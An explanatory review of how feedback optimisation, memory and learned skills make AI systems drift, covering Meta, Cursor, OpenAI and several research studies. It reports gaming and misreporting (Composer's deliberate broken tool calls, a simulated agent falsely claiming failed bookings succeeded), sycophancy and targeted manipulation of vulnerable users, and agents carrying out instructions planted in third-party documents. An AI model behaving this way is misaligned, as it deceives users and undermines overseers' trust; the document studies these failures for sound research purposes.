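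Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, but Meta has enough traffic to collect many hearts. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. If half of new users normally stay, that means about 52% compared with 50%. But people who already like the chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes users stay.

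Meta trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a user would give a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. However, Meta hadn't optimised any of those versions directly for hearts, and the test didn't compare the score with user satisfaction.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to hearts. In all three, the reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

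| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts in the A/B test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts per million messages rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with the lower weight and to 1,280 with the higher one. The confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one user may send many.

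Han and colleagues put the drop in helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret, because the score comes from a reward model trained on pairs of answers and has no natural zero. Such a model predicts how often annotators would prefer one answer to another. If the first answer scores D points higher, the prediction is

1 / (1 + e^(−D))

If the published scores are on this scale, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, which is a real loss but smaller than it sounds when stated as "16%".

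Users tended to give a heart as they left a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In the training data, the end of the conversation explained both the goodbye and the heart. The reward model learned to score goodbyes highly, and training on those scores led the chatbot to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. One high-scoring reply answered a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you". In another conversation, a user repeatedly typed gibberish, and the version with the highest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye.

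Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users may not have missed some of these, such as "How can I help you further?", but asking fewer questions can shorten conversations, which can raise the rate of hearts per message even if users are no happier. For example, if 100 conversations of ten messages each produce one heart in total, the rate is 0.1%. If each conversation ends after eight messages instead, the same heart gives a rate of 0.125%, a 25% increase.

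This probably explains only part of the increase. The replies also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may want a warmer tone. However, the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone and style. They preferred the version with the lower weight. They suggest rewarding a high heart score only when the reply is also helpful enough, so that a goodbye would still be rewarded at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

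### When engagement is the goal

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated target was engagement itself, which it measured over a week in two ways. *Breadth* is how regularly the average user is active, and *depth* is the average amount of activity among users who are active at all.

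Meta needs both measures because depth, the average number of messages per user, can rise when people leave. If five users each send two messages a week and five others each send 20, the average is 11. An update that drives away the five light users would raise the average to 20, although nobody would be sending more messages.

Meta released eight versions of its model after the public launch in July 2024, and seven raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, so the method worked well by Meta's own standard. But engagement is only a proxy for what users want, because extra activity can come from habit as well as enjoyment.

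Version 12 was the exception. In its A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team steered training with reward models trained mainly on annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging. They tracked how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, with 50% meaning no difference. On the reward model built from user traffic, version 12 won 70.7% of these comparisons, while successful versions had typically won 50% to 65%. On the one built from internal conversations, version 12 won only 43.7%.

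Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised the model beyond the range where the reward model was reliable, as the theory of overoptimisation would predict. They now keep the win rate below 65% and aim for 60%. The next three versions stayed below 65%, and engagement improved again.

One failed release is weak evidence for a precise limit. The team also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after version 12 to reduce emoji use, which could have contributed to the recovery. Emojis alone probably didn't cause the failure, because their use had also jumped in version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%. A ceiling would also flag a version that really was much better. The disagreement between the two reward models seems a more useful warning than the 70.7% alone.

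Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what users would do, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. They found four biases that make these models unsuitable as a direct reward:

| Bias | What happens in the data | What it can teach a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed feedback | Users ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs up to the final answer. | Give a long answer instead of asking. |
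| Ending bias | Users give a thumbs up at the end, when thanks and good wishes are common. | Flatter the user and wish them a good night. |
| Uneven ratios | The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. | Recognise the type of conversation instead of judging the reply. |
| Confounding context | Users' reactions depend partly on earlier replies. | Respond to the mood of the conversation instead of improving the latest reply. |

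The ending bias is the same problem Han and colleagues found with hearts. Nie and colleagues therefore use predictions of whether a user will continue or give a thumbs up only as extra scores when selecting training examples.

Removing a bias from the reward may not remove it from the model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't raise the reward. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model imitating and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations.

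### A new version every five hours

Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. Because the cycles are short, the model learns from reactions to its own recent behaviour rather than to the behaviour of a much older version.

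Cursor trains Composer on how programmers react to its work, as a proxy for what they want. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give baselines or confidence intervals. The first two measures resemble the reactions that Cursor rewards, so they show that training improved the proxies. The shorter wait benefits users directly.

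Composer also found ways to avoid penalties. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a task with probability p. Attempting the task then earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Cursor's Composer model learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a broken call earned a reward of zero. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, a real attempt with probability p of success earns 2p − 1 on average, which is worse than zero when p is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a real attempt is better whenever p is above zero.

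Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, a problem that was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Programmers do want questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made an extra question score worse than an edit. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

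Meta's heart-trained models had the opposite problem and asked too few questions. Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and asking a question delays that. Composer's penalties came from edits, so it could avoid them by asking a question instead. Neither reward depended enough on whether the question was needed.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live products gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with, because real users are "less forgiving" than a benchmark and each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition produces a better model. That is correct, but the dispute is over whether the reward does capture what users want.

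Cursor's example of the clarifying questions doesn't support the argument well, because Cursor found the problem through its monitoring, and a user who gets a sensible question has no obvious reason to complain. Users are much better at exposing faults they can see, such as a program that won't start. For such faults, live training has an advantage over a simulation, where a model that cheats may get a higher score.

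Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit creates a security hole that somebody discovers two weeks later, Cursor could have released up to 67 newer versions by then. Training would have counted the edit as a success if the programmer kept it and moved on. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished result. This should help with incomplete work, but not with faults that users can't see.

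### How flattery passed OpenAI's tests

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users, although it had done well with the people who tried it before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company used these ratings as one proxy for helpfulness. It believes this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

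OpenAI doesn't give the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how a small change could matter. Suppose the exporter asks whether a buyer is to blame for a dispute, and the model can give a candid or a flattering answer:

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total with 30% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
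| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Increasing the weight on thumbs ratings from 30% to 40% makes the flattering answer score highest. Training can then change many answers at once, even though each reward still measures what it did before.

OpenAI's usual evaluations generally looked good, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

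*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives more detail about this decision. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to continue conversations and praise people. Three employees said this team had set up a channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

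OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users quickly complained about absurd praise, and one showed ChatGPT praising the idea of a café for soggy cereal. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

This partly supports Cursor's argument, since public complaints exposed a fault that the A/B test had missed. But the complaints were about obvious flattery. OpenAI restored the previous version, from late March, as the default, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can't show how far the current one has already drifted.

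The use of such signals went beyond this one update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers shown side by side in ChatGPT. People who worked on the model said that early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet these versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers, and the approach greatly increased the number of daily users. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

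The harm may be more serious than irritation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't show what the April update caused, because it was available for only a few days and some of the cases involved earlier or later versions. OpenAI and some others also consider it unclear to what extent chatbots cause such crises rather than just accompany them.

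### What OpenAI optimises for now

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

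Accomplishing what one came for is close to the benefit itself, whereas returning is only a proxy for it. In the A/B test, the version that OpenAI soon withdrew had done better on daily return. Return over many months may be better evidence, but people can also come back to something that harms them. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused some of the problems, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

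OpenAI also continued to pursue growth. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and linked to a memo with a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to the report that Low reprints, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has adjusted its training to keep these signals from becoming too powerful, and that it balances them with expert review and extensive testing. A company can pursue growth and still serve its users, but a target for daily users gives it a reason to keep changes that raise the count even when it's unclear whether they help users.

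Users disagreed about what counted as an improvement. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less effusive than GPT-4o, and many people found it cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, but in January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in February. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users were still choosing it every day. A company that simply followed the majority would have ignored these users' attachment, which was sincere but isn't enough to tell whether the model was good for them.

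### Harming only the users who approve

A model can treat a few users very differently from the rest without this showing in the averages. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, to produce more conversations like those the users rated highly and fewer like those they rated poorly.

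In one setting, users asked for help with a problem such as the temptation to take drugs. Most gave better ratings to responsible advice, but a minority approved when the model encouraged them to give in. The model could read a description of each user, and even when only 2% belonged to the minority, it learned to encourage them while treating nearly everyone else appropriately.

To calculate the incentive, suppose there are 100 users, and a thumbs up is worth +1 and a thumbs down −1. Two users give encouragement a thumbs up and responsible advice a thumbs down, while the other 98 do the opposite.

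| What the model does | Total rating |
| --- | --- |
| Gives everyone responsible advice | 98 − 2 = 96 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 − 98 = −96 |
| Encourages only the two who approve | 98 + 2 = 100 |

Targeting the two gives the highest total. That would be true even if they were two in a million, as long as the model could recognise them, though the model might then encounter them too rarely in training to learn the difference.

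In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to respond badly when the model mentioned it, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

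Mixing in safety data didn't solve the problem either. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it reduced the harmful encouragement only a little, while making the model look safer on standard tests. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A/B tests that average over all users could miss the same behaviour, so the results from Meta and OpenAI can't rule it out.

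These experiments show what training can produce, but they don't measure how often that happens in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and had language models play the users. They also described the minority as gullible or dependent, although the model still learned to target those users in a variant without that description. Real users give less obvious clues, but they reveal much more about themselves over months of use.

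In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University examined what happens when a model can't identify which users want approval. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to improve the emotional reactions of simulated users. The share of these users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from 0% to 50%. The researchers then gave the model 1,000 real accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit, half of them by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault.

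The original model told 34% of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong, and named no fault. Training without approval-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged, but each ten-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by three to four points. The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before, but it was more likely to approve of both.

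The model's rate of approval rose almost as much when people at fault asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong (about 11 points) as when they made no such request (13 points). Users who want approval can therefore change the answers given to users who ask for honesty.

One reason may be that the reward seldom penalized the model for approving of users. The model rarely challenged anyone during training, so users who would have welcomed criticism had few chances to reward it. If approval greatly pleases one group and only slightly lowers the reward from everyone else, it can raise the average reward even when that group is a minority.

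Targeting reappeared when the researchers stated each user's goal during training. When people wanted approval, the model then gave it at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. When people at fault did not want approval, it approved of them less often than the original model had. Zhang and colleagues also tested models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. When people at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models approved of them more often than the models they were built from did, but those models differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

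Zhang and colleagues, like Williams and colleagues, used small models and simulated users, so the size of either effect in a commercial product is unknown. But the difference between hidden and stated goals matters for an assistant with a user profile. If its maker trained one model on thanks from many exporters, without their profiles, an exporter who wanted blunt advice could get softer letters because other exporters liked them. If the training included the profiles, the model could learn to reassure an exporter whose profile recorded that they like reassurance after a dispute, even when the buyer was right.

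## Can an agent drift through its memory and skills alone?

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI changed their models' weights. An agent with fixed weights can drift too, because the model reads different text whenever the agent's memory or skills change.

Suppose the exporter's assistant keeps six records of how it answered complaints. The log marks the three replies that offered a discount as successes and the three that explained the terms of sale as failures. When a new complaint arrives, the software adds all six records to the model's prompt, and the model offers a discount based on them. If the exporter deletes the records, the same model goes back to explaining the terms.

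More than one rule can fit the same records. If every buyer in the six records had received damaged benches, both "offer a discount when the goods are damaged" and "offer a discount to anyone who writes" would fit. To tell the two rules apart, the model would need a record of a buyer whose goods were fine. Its training may still favour the narrower, more sensible rule, but perhaps not strongly enough to outweigh a row of successes.

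### One generous refund

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested this with 40 constructed cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model three successful and three failed episodes, then a new request. In the customer service cases, the instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, and the memory listed how often each action had reached that score. A self-improving assistant might keep a similar log of success rates.

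In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with good ratings against the interests of users or other stakeholders. Without the memory, no model did so. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

The team also simulated a customer service agent that built up its memory from nothing over 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The team found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. By contrast, models that retrained themselves on their own tasks became less safe gradually.

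This was one simulation with ten test requests, so the exact timing means little. The refund is a plausible cause, judging by the logs, but deleting that one record and rerunning the simulation would be a stronger test.

The 60% figure also doesn't estimate how often real assistants go wrong. The researchers wrote the episodes so that past ratings favoured a bad action, and none of the ratings came from real customers. In their published instructions, they tell one simulated customer to give high scores only to a salesperson who lies about the product. The cases do show that a capable model will often take a bad action if the ratings in its memory favour it.

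When Shao, Ren and colleagues told the models to treat memories as references and decide independently, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction can make a model rely less on its records, but it doesn't add the missing information about when a refund is appropriate.

Memory can also weaken behaviour that nobody rated, such as refusing harmful requests. In another experiment, a coding agent summarised useful strategies from ordinary programming tasks. Adding these notes cut its model's refusal rate for malicious software requests from 99.4% to 54.4%. The instruction to treat memories as references raised the rate only to 66.9%. Part of the drop may come from putting a long text about successful work before the request, regardless of which strategies it describes.

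### Can training make a model resist its memory?

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 41 cases of the same kind to test models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. In some runs, a separate language model, the supervisor, reviewed the tasks, reasoning and results, and a summary of the problems it found went into the instructions for the next step. The table shows the number of cases in which an 8-billion-parameter model resisted the misleading memory.

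| Version of the model | Sales (10 cases) | Service (10) | Medicine (11) | Finance (10) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-training | 1 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 25 (61.0%) |
| After self-training | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 14 (34.1%) |
| With fixed safety instructions | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 18 (43.9%) |
| With the supervisor | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 30 (73.2%) |

The supervisor did much better than the fixed instructions, but the comparison favoured it. Its rules included warnings about "unnecessary freebies" and excessive apologies, which is close to what the service cases test, while the fixed instructions only banned reward hacking in general terms. Results also varied across the six models that Shi and colleagues trained with a supervisor. Three ended up more resistant than before self-training, and three ended up less resistant.

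ANCHOR works by changing the weights, so it can't repair an assistant whose weights stay fixed. But it suggests that the choice of model matters, because the same misleading records affect some models much more than others.

### What thanks can teach about permission

A user can cause a similar problem by thanking an agent for good work. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared two ways of learning from such thanks. OpenClaw-RL retrains the model on a judge's scores. MetaClaw doesn't change the model's weights. Instead, after each session, a language model writes at most three new skills that the agent can load in later sessions.

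During the learning phase, a simulated user asked the agent to read a document or message and carry out the task described in it. When the agent did everything the task called for, the user thanked it. The researchers then gave the agent new documents in which a third party had placed a similar request. This time the user asked only for a report or a summary, so the agent should not have acted on the request.

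The table shows how often it carried out the request anyway, averaged over five types of task.

| Model | Before learning skills | After learning skills | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 53.5% | 7.2% | 46.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0% | 38.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Inkling-Small | 2.2% | 16.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

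Keeping the weights fixed did not protect against drift. For all three models tested both ways, the average rate rose at least as much with learned skills as with retraining, though each set of skills came from only twelve conversations. The change varied widely between tasks. The rate rose in 15 of 20 model-task combinations with learned skills, and in 8 of 15 with retraining.

The agents had learned to do what a document asks, but they should have learned to do so only when the user wants it. Both rules fit the learning phase, because the user had given permission every time. An exporter who often tells her assistant to "do what the buyer asks" could teach it the same thing. If she later asks for a summary of a stranger's email that requests her price list, the assistant might also send the stranger the list.

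Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the conversations Qwen3.8-27B learned from on one of the tasks. After twelve conversations in which the user thanked it for carrying out the request, it acted without permission 35.8% of the time. Adding twelve conversations about documents that contained no request left the rate at 35.0%. When the researchers put a request in those documents and the user thanked the agent for leaving it alone, the rate fell to 5.8%. Lowering the rate took examples in which permission was missing, which more ordinary use didn't supply.

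The faulty rule is sometimes written in a learned skill. One skill included a rule to "execute each instruction exactly once" when a file contained instructions, without checking what the user wanted. But in another case, all six of the agent's loaded skills were about the format of its replies. Their examples happened to show the agent creating a file that a document contained instructions to create, and the agent went on to do this without permission 45% of the time. An exporter checking these skills for a bad rule could easily miss the problem.

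A success rate could also miss this drift. In one task, GPT-OSS-20B had to send a colleague a summary of an email. Learning skills raised the share of summaries it delivered from 44.2% to 97.5%, but in 62.5% of the conversations the model also added someone to a chat channel without permission.

Marking text from outside sources and telling the agent to act on it only with the user's permission roughly halved the problem. On one task, the rate fell from 97.5% to 47.5% with learned skills and from 95.0% to 37.5% with retraining. The rate was zero before any learning, so a test before release wouldn't have revealed how the agent would behave after a few weeks of learning from users' thanks.

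The thanks in this study were fixed phrases from a simulated user, and the learning phase was short. Real users give more varied feedback over months, including complaints when an agent oversteps. Those complaints should help if the user notices what the agent did.

### An assistant that learns to keep quiet

Feedback can also teach an agent to do too little. Coco is a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. It counts a decision to offer help as right if the user accepts and wrong if the user rejects the offer. When Coco stays silent, it gets no such feedback. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deep Personalization* that an assistant which learns only from these reactions may intervene less and less, and so receive less and less feedback.

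Suppose the exporter would welcome half of all offers to draft a reminder. The chance that she dismisses the first three is one in eight. If the assistant then stops offering, it will never learn that she would have welcomed many later offers. A skill in SELM can get stuck in the same way after a few hard tasks.

To remedy this, Coco looks back over its notes for moments when it stayed silent and the user then repeated the same operation, got stuck or asked an AI for help. It treats the silence as a mistake and learns from a corrected decision. Shao, Bian and colleagues acknowledge that this finds only possible chances to help, and that the user may not have wanted help. Coco will offer help the next time, and the user's reaction can correct some of these guesses.

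Ten people used Coco on their own computers for a week. This version kept its weights fixed and revised a list of written rules about when to help. The team counted a thumbs up as a hit, a thumbs down or a dismissal as a false alarm, and a request made while Coco was silent as a miss. They combined these into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The average rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, six of the ten users had a score of zero because Coco made no helpful suggestions, and all six later received some that they rated helpful.

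Coco probably did improve, but the score has a weakness. As the team also points out, users may want help without asking for it. Suppose a user's log contains four hits, six false alarms and six misses. F1 is 8/20, or 0.40. If the user gives up asking for help and nothing else changes, the misses disappear and F1 rises to 8/14, or 0.57. The study also had no group using Coco without the look back, so we can't tell from it how much that step contributed.

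Correcting for silence can make an agent interrupt too often. On a benchmark with simulated users, the same model and method raised the share of wanted help that Coco offered from 17% to 49%, but also raised false alarms from 5% to 25%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how disruptive an interruption is for the user.

### Too many skills, or too few?

An agent's skill library can also get worse as a whole, even if no single skill is harmful. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *library drift* for a gradual loss of quality through unchecked growth, redundancy or premature pruning. The right skill is harder to find in a large library, but an agent that deletes skills too quickly loses good ones that failed a few times by chance.

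Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, solves programming tasks and writes new skills from groups of similar failures. It scores each skill by

(successes − failures) / trials

and retires the skill if the score is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. That means a success rate of 45% or less. The library holds at most 50 active skills, and when it is full, a new skill replaces the one with the lowest score. Retired skills stay on file, so the agent can bring them back.

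The team ran several versions for 100 rounds, three times each, and tested them on 40 tasks that the agent hadn't learned from. The table compares the average share of tasks solved in the first ten rounds and the last ten.

| Version | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| No skills | +0.2 |
| Default | +32.8 |
| Up to 100 active skills | +31.7 |
| No guidance on how to write skills | +18.7 |
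| Retires skills that score 0 or lower after 20 trials | −1.9 |

Strict pruning eliminated the entire gain. Doubling the size of the library made little difference on average, though results varied more between runs. The experiment therefore supports the warning about premature pruning much better than the warning about growth. A library of 100 skills is still small, so growth could matter more in a larger one.

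Zhang, Cui and colleagues also tested the default on larger programming tasks, where its success rate rose from 65% to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds. Some of that rise is probably luck, because they report the best round. On the smaller tasks, even the version with no skills peaked about nine points above its starting score.

### A floor under the library

Zhang, Cui and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a library can drag the agent down. Let p₀ be the agent's expected success rate without skills. Then, under certain conditions,

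expected success rate ≥ p₀ − (τ + ε) − Cδ

Here τ is the retirement threshold of 0.10, and C is the maximum number of active skills. ε is the error allowed in the estimate of what a skill contributes, and δ is the chance that the error is larger. If the library had no size limit, the last term could grow without bound and the formula would not guarantee anything.

With 100 trials per skill and δ = 0.001, ε is about 0.20. Since C is 50, the total margin is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35. The agent in the experiment solved about 26% of the tasks without skills, so its guaranteed minimum is below zero and rules out no decline. If it had solved 80%, its success rate could still fall to 45% without violating the guarantee.

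The proof has three conditions:

- For each task, the agent uses either one active skill or none, and using none gives its normal success rate.
- The score correctly estimates, on average, how much a skill adds to the success rate without it.
- Each skill has had enough trials for the estimate to be reliable.

The retirement rule doesn't meet the condition on the score, because it never subtracts the success rate without the skill. If the agent solves 26% of tasks alone and a skill raises this to 44%, the skill scores −0.12 and the agent retires it. If the agent solves 80% alone and a skill lowers this to 60%, the skill scores +0.20 and stays. So the guarantee doesn't cover the rule the agent uses. This may also help explain why strict pruning did so badly. It retired any skill that succeeded in no more than half its trials, even though succeeding in half would have been a great improvement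 on those tasks. The team blames unlucky early results, which could also have contributed.

A personal assistant can take months to collect enough trials for this rule. If the exporter uses the quotation skill three times every Monday, it reaches 100 trials in the 34th week. Until then the rule can't retire the skill, however bad it is. Her letters have no automatic tests, so the rule would also have to rely on whatever is recorded as a success in her log.

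### Repairing the library

Retiring a skill is a crude remedy for a small fault. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) compares a neglected skill library to software with *technical debt*, meaning shortcuts and defects that cause trouble later. For example, a skill may work alone but produce a date in a format that the next skill can't read. Correcting the date during one task leaves the fault in the skill for later tasks.

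SkillOps merges duplicate skills, repairs those that often fail and retires little-used ones that have a duplicate. It also adds missing checks and converters between skills that don't fit together. It does this with fixed rules and almost no calls to a language model.

The team tested it on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. The full system, which also has its own planner, completed 79.5% of the tasks with maintenance and 71.9% without it. When seven other agents received the maintained library of 200 skills, their success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. Maintenance may help the full system more because its planner can use the added checks and converters, which other agents may ignore.

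Song and colleagues then enlarged the library from 200 to 2,000 skills while raising the share of defective ones from 15% to 90%. SkillOps's success rate stayed at about 80%, while those of five agents without maintenance fell by 0 to 7.5 points, which is surprisingly little given how much larger and more defective the library became.

SkillOps finished 31 points ahead of the best of these agents, but that lead is misleading because the other agents had to work out details such as which object to pick up. When the team supplied these details in an earlier test with 200 skills, the best of the other agents scored 70.6% instead of 51.0%, while SkillOps scored 79.5% in both tests.

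The team also made the defective skills by damaging real ones in ways that SkillOps looks for, such as removing a check or copying a skill. Real libraries can have defects that don't fit these patterns. SkillOps finds duplicates by looking for identical code, so it could miss two payment reminder skills that share no wording, even if one makes the assistant patient with late payers and the other makes it threaten them with a lawyer.

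## How can drift be detected and limited?

Rules like those of SkillOps can detect copied code or a missing check in a skill, but they can't show whether a payment reminder skill brings in money or drives buyers away. To find that out, the maker has to compare what happens with and without the skill.

Comparing success rates in the log for tasks with and without a skill can be misleading. Suppose the assistant loads the quotation skill for 80 routine quotations and gets 85% of them right, then handles 20 unusual requests without the skill and gets 40% right. The skill seems to more than double the success rate, but if the assistant would have got 90% of the routine quotations right on its own, the skill lowers its success rate on them. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, explains that such a comparison isn't causal, because the agent chose which tasks to use the skill for.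 In a study by Cho and Park that Zhang reviews, an agent did better on tasks for which it retrieved a skill than on other tasks, but worse than it did on those same tasks with skills disabled.

### Withholding skills at random

If the assistant flips a coin for each task to decide whether a skill is available, the tasks with and without the skill differ only by chance, apart from the skill itself. The difference between their success rates therefore estimates the skill's effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that finding out what would have happened otherwise is the only way to avoid the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

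Even if an assistant has a hundred skills, their effects can be measured without a separate experiment for each. In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) withheld many skills at once. They drew 12 random sets of skills, giving each skill a 40% chance of being in each set, and ran an agent with every set on the same 15 AppWorld tasks, for a total of 180 runs per model. They measured a skill's effect on a task as the success rate with the sets that included it minus the success rate with the sets that didn't.

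One skill had the agent check that the names in a note matched the user's contacts before requesting payments. The skill raised the success rate by 50 percentage points on tasks that involved settling shared expenses and lowered it by 67 points on single-app tasks, so its average effect was close to zero. The team reports that over 90% of GPT-5.1's 103 skills helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

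That share is probably too high. The team counted a skill as mixed if its best and worst effects were at least 40 points apart, but each estimate has a standard error of up to 29 points. Even if the standard error were 15 points, the best and worst of 15 estimates for a skill with no effect would typically be about 50 points apart.

Still, the measurements are useful. GPT-5.1's success rate on one set of test tasks rose by 7.5 points when the agent hid skills that had hurt performance on similar tasks. Hiding the skills with the best scores instead lowered performance by 4.7 points, so a shorter prompt alone can't explain the gain. A usage count would not have helped, because the original agent loads its whole skill library for every task.

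Withholding tests only what the assistant would otherwise have used. If the customs skill never loads, removing it changes nothing, and its estimated effect is zero whether it is useless or could save the exporter €6,000. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express this for stored memories as

effect of storing a memory = chance of retrieving it × effect once retrieved

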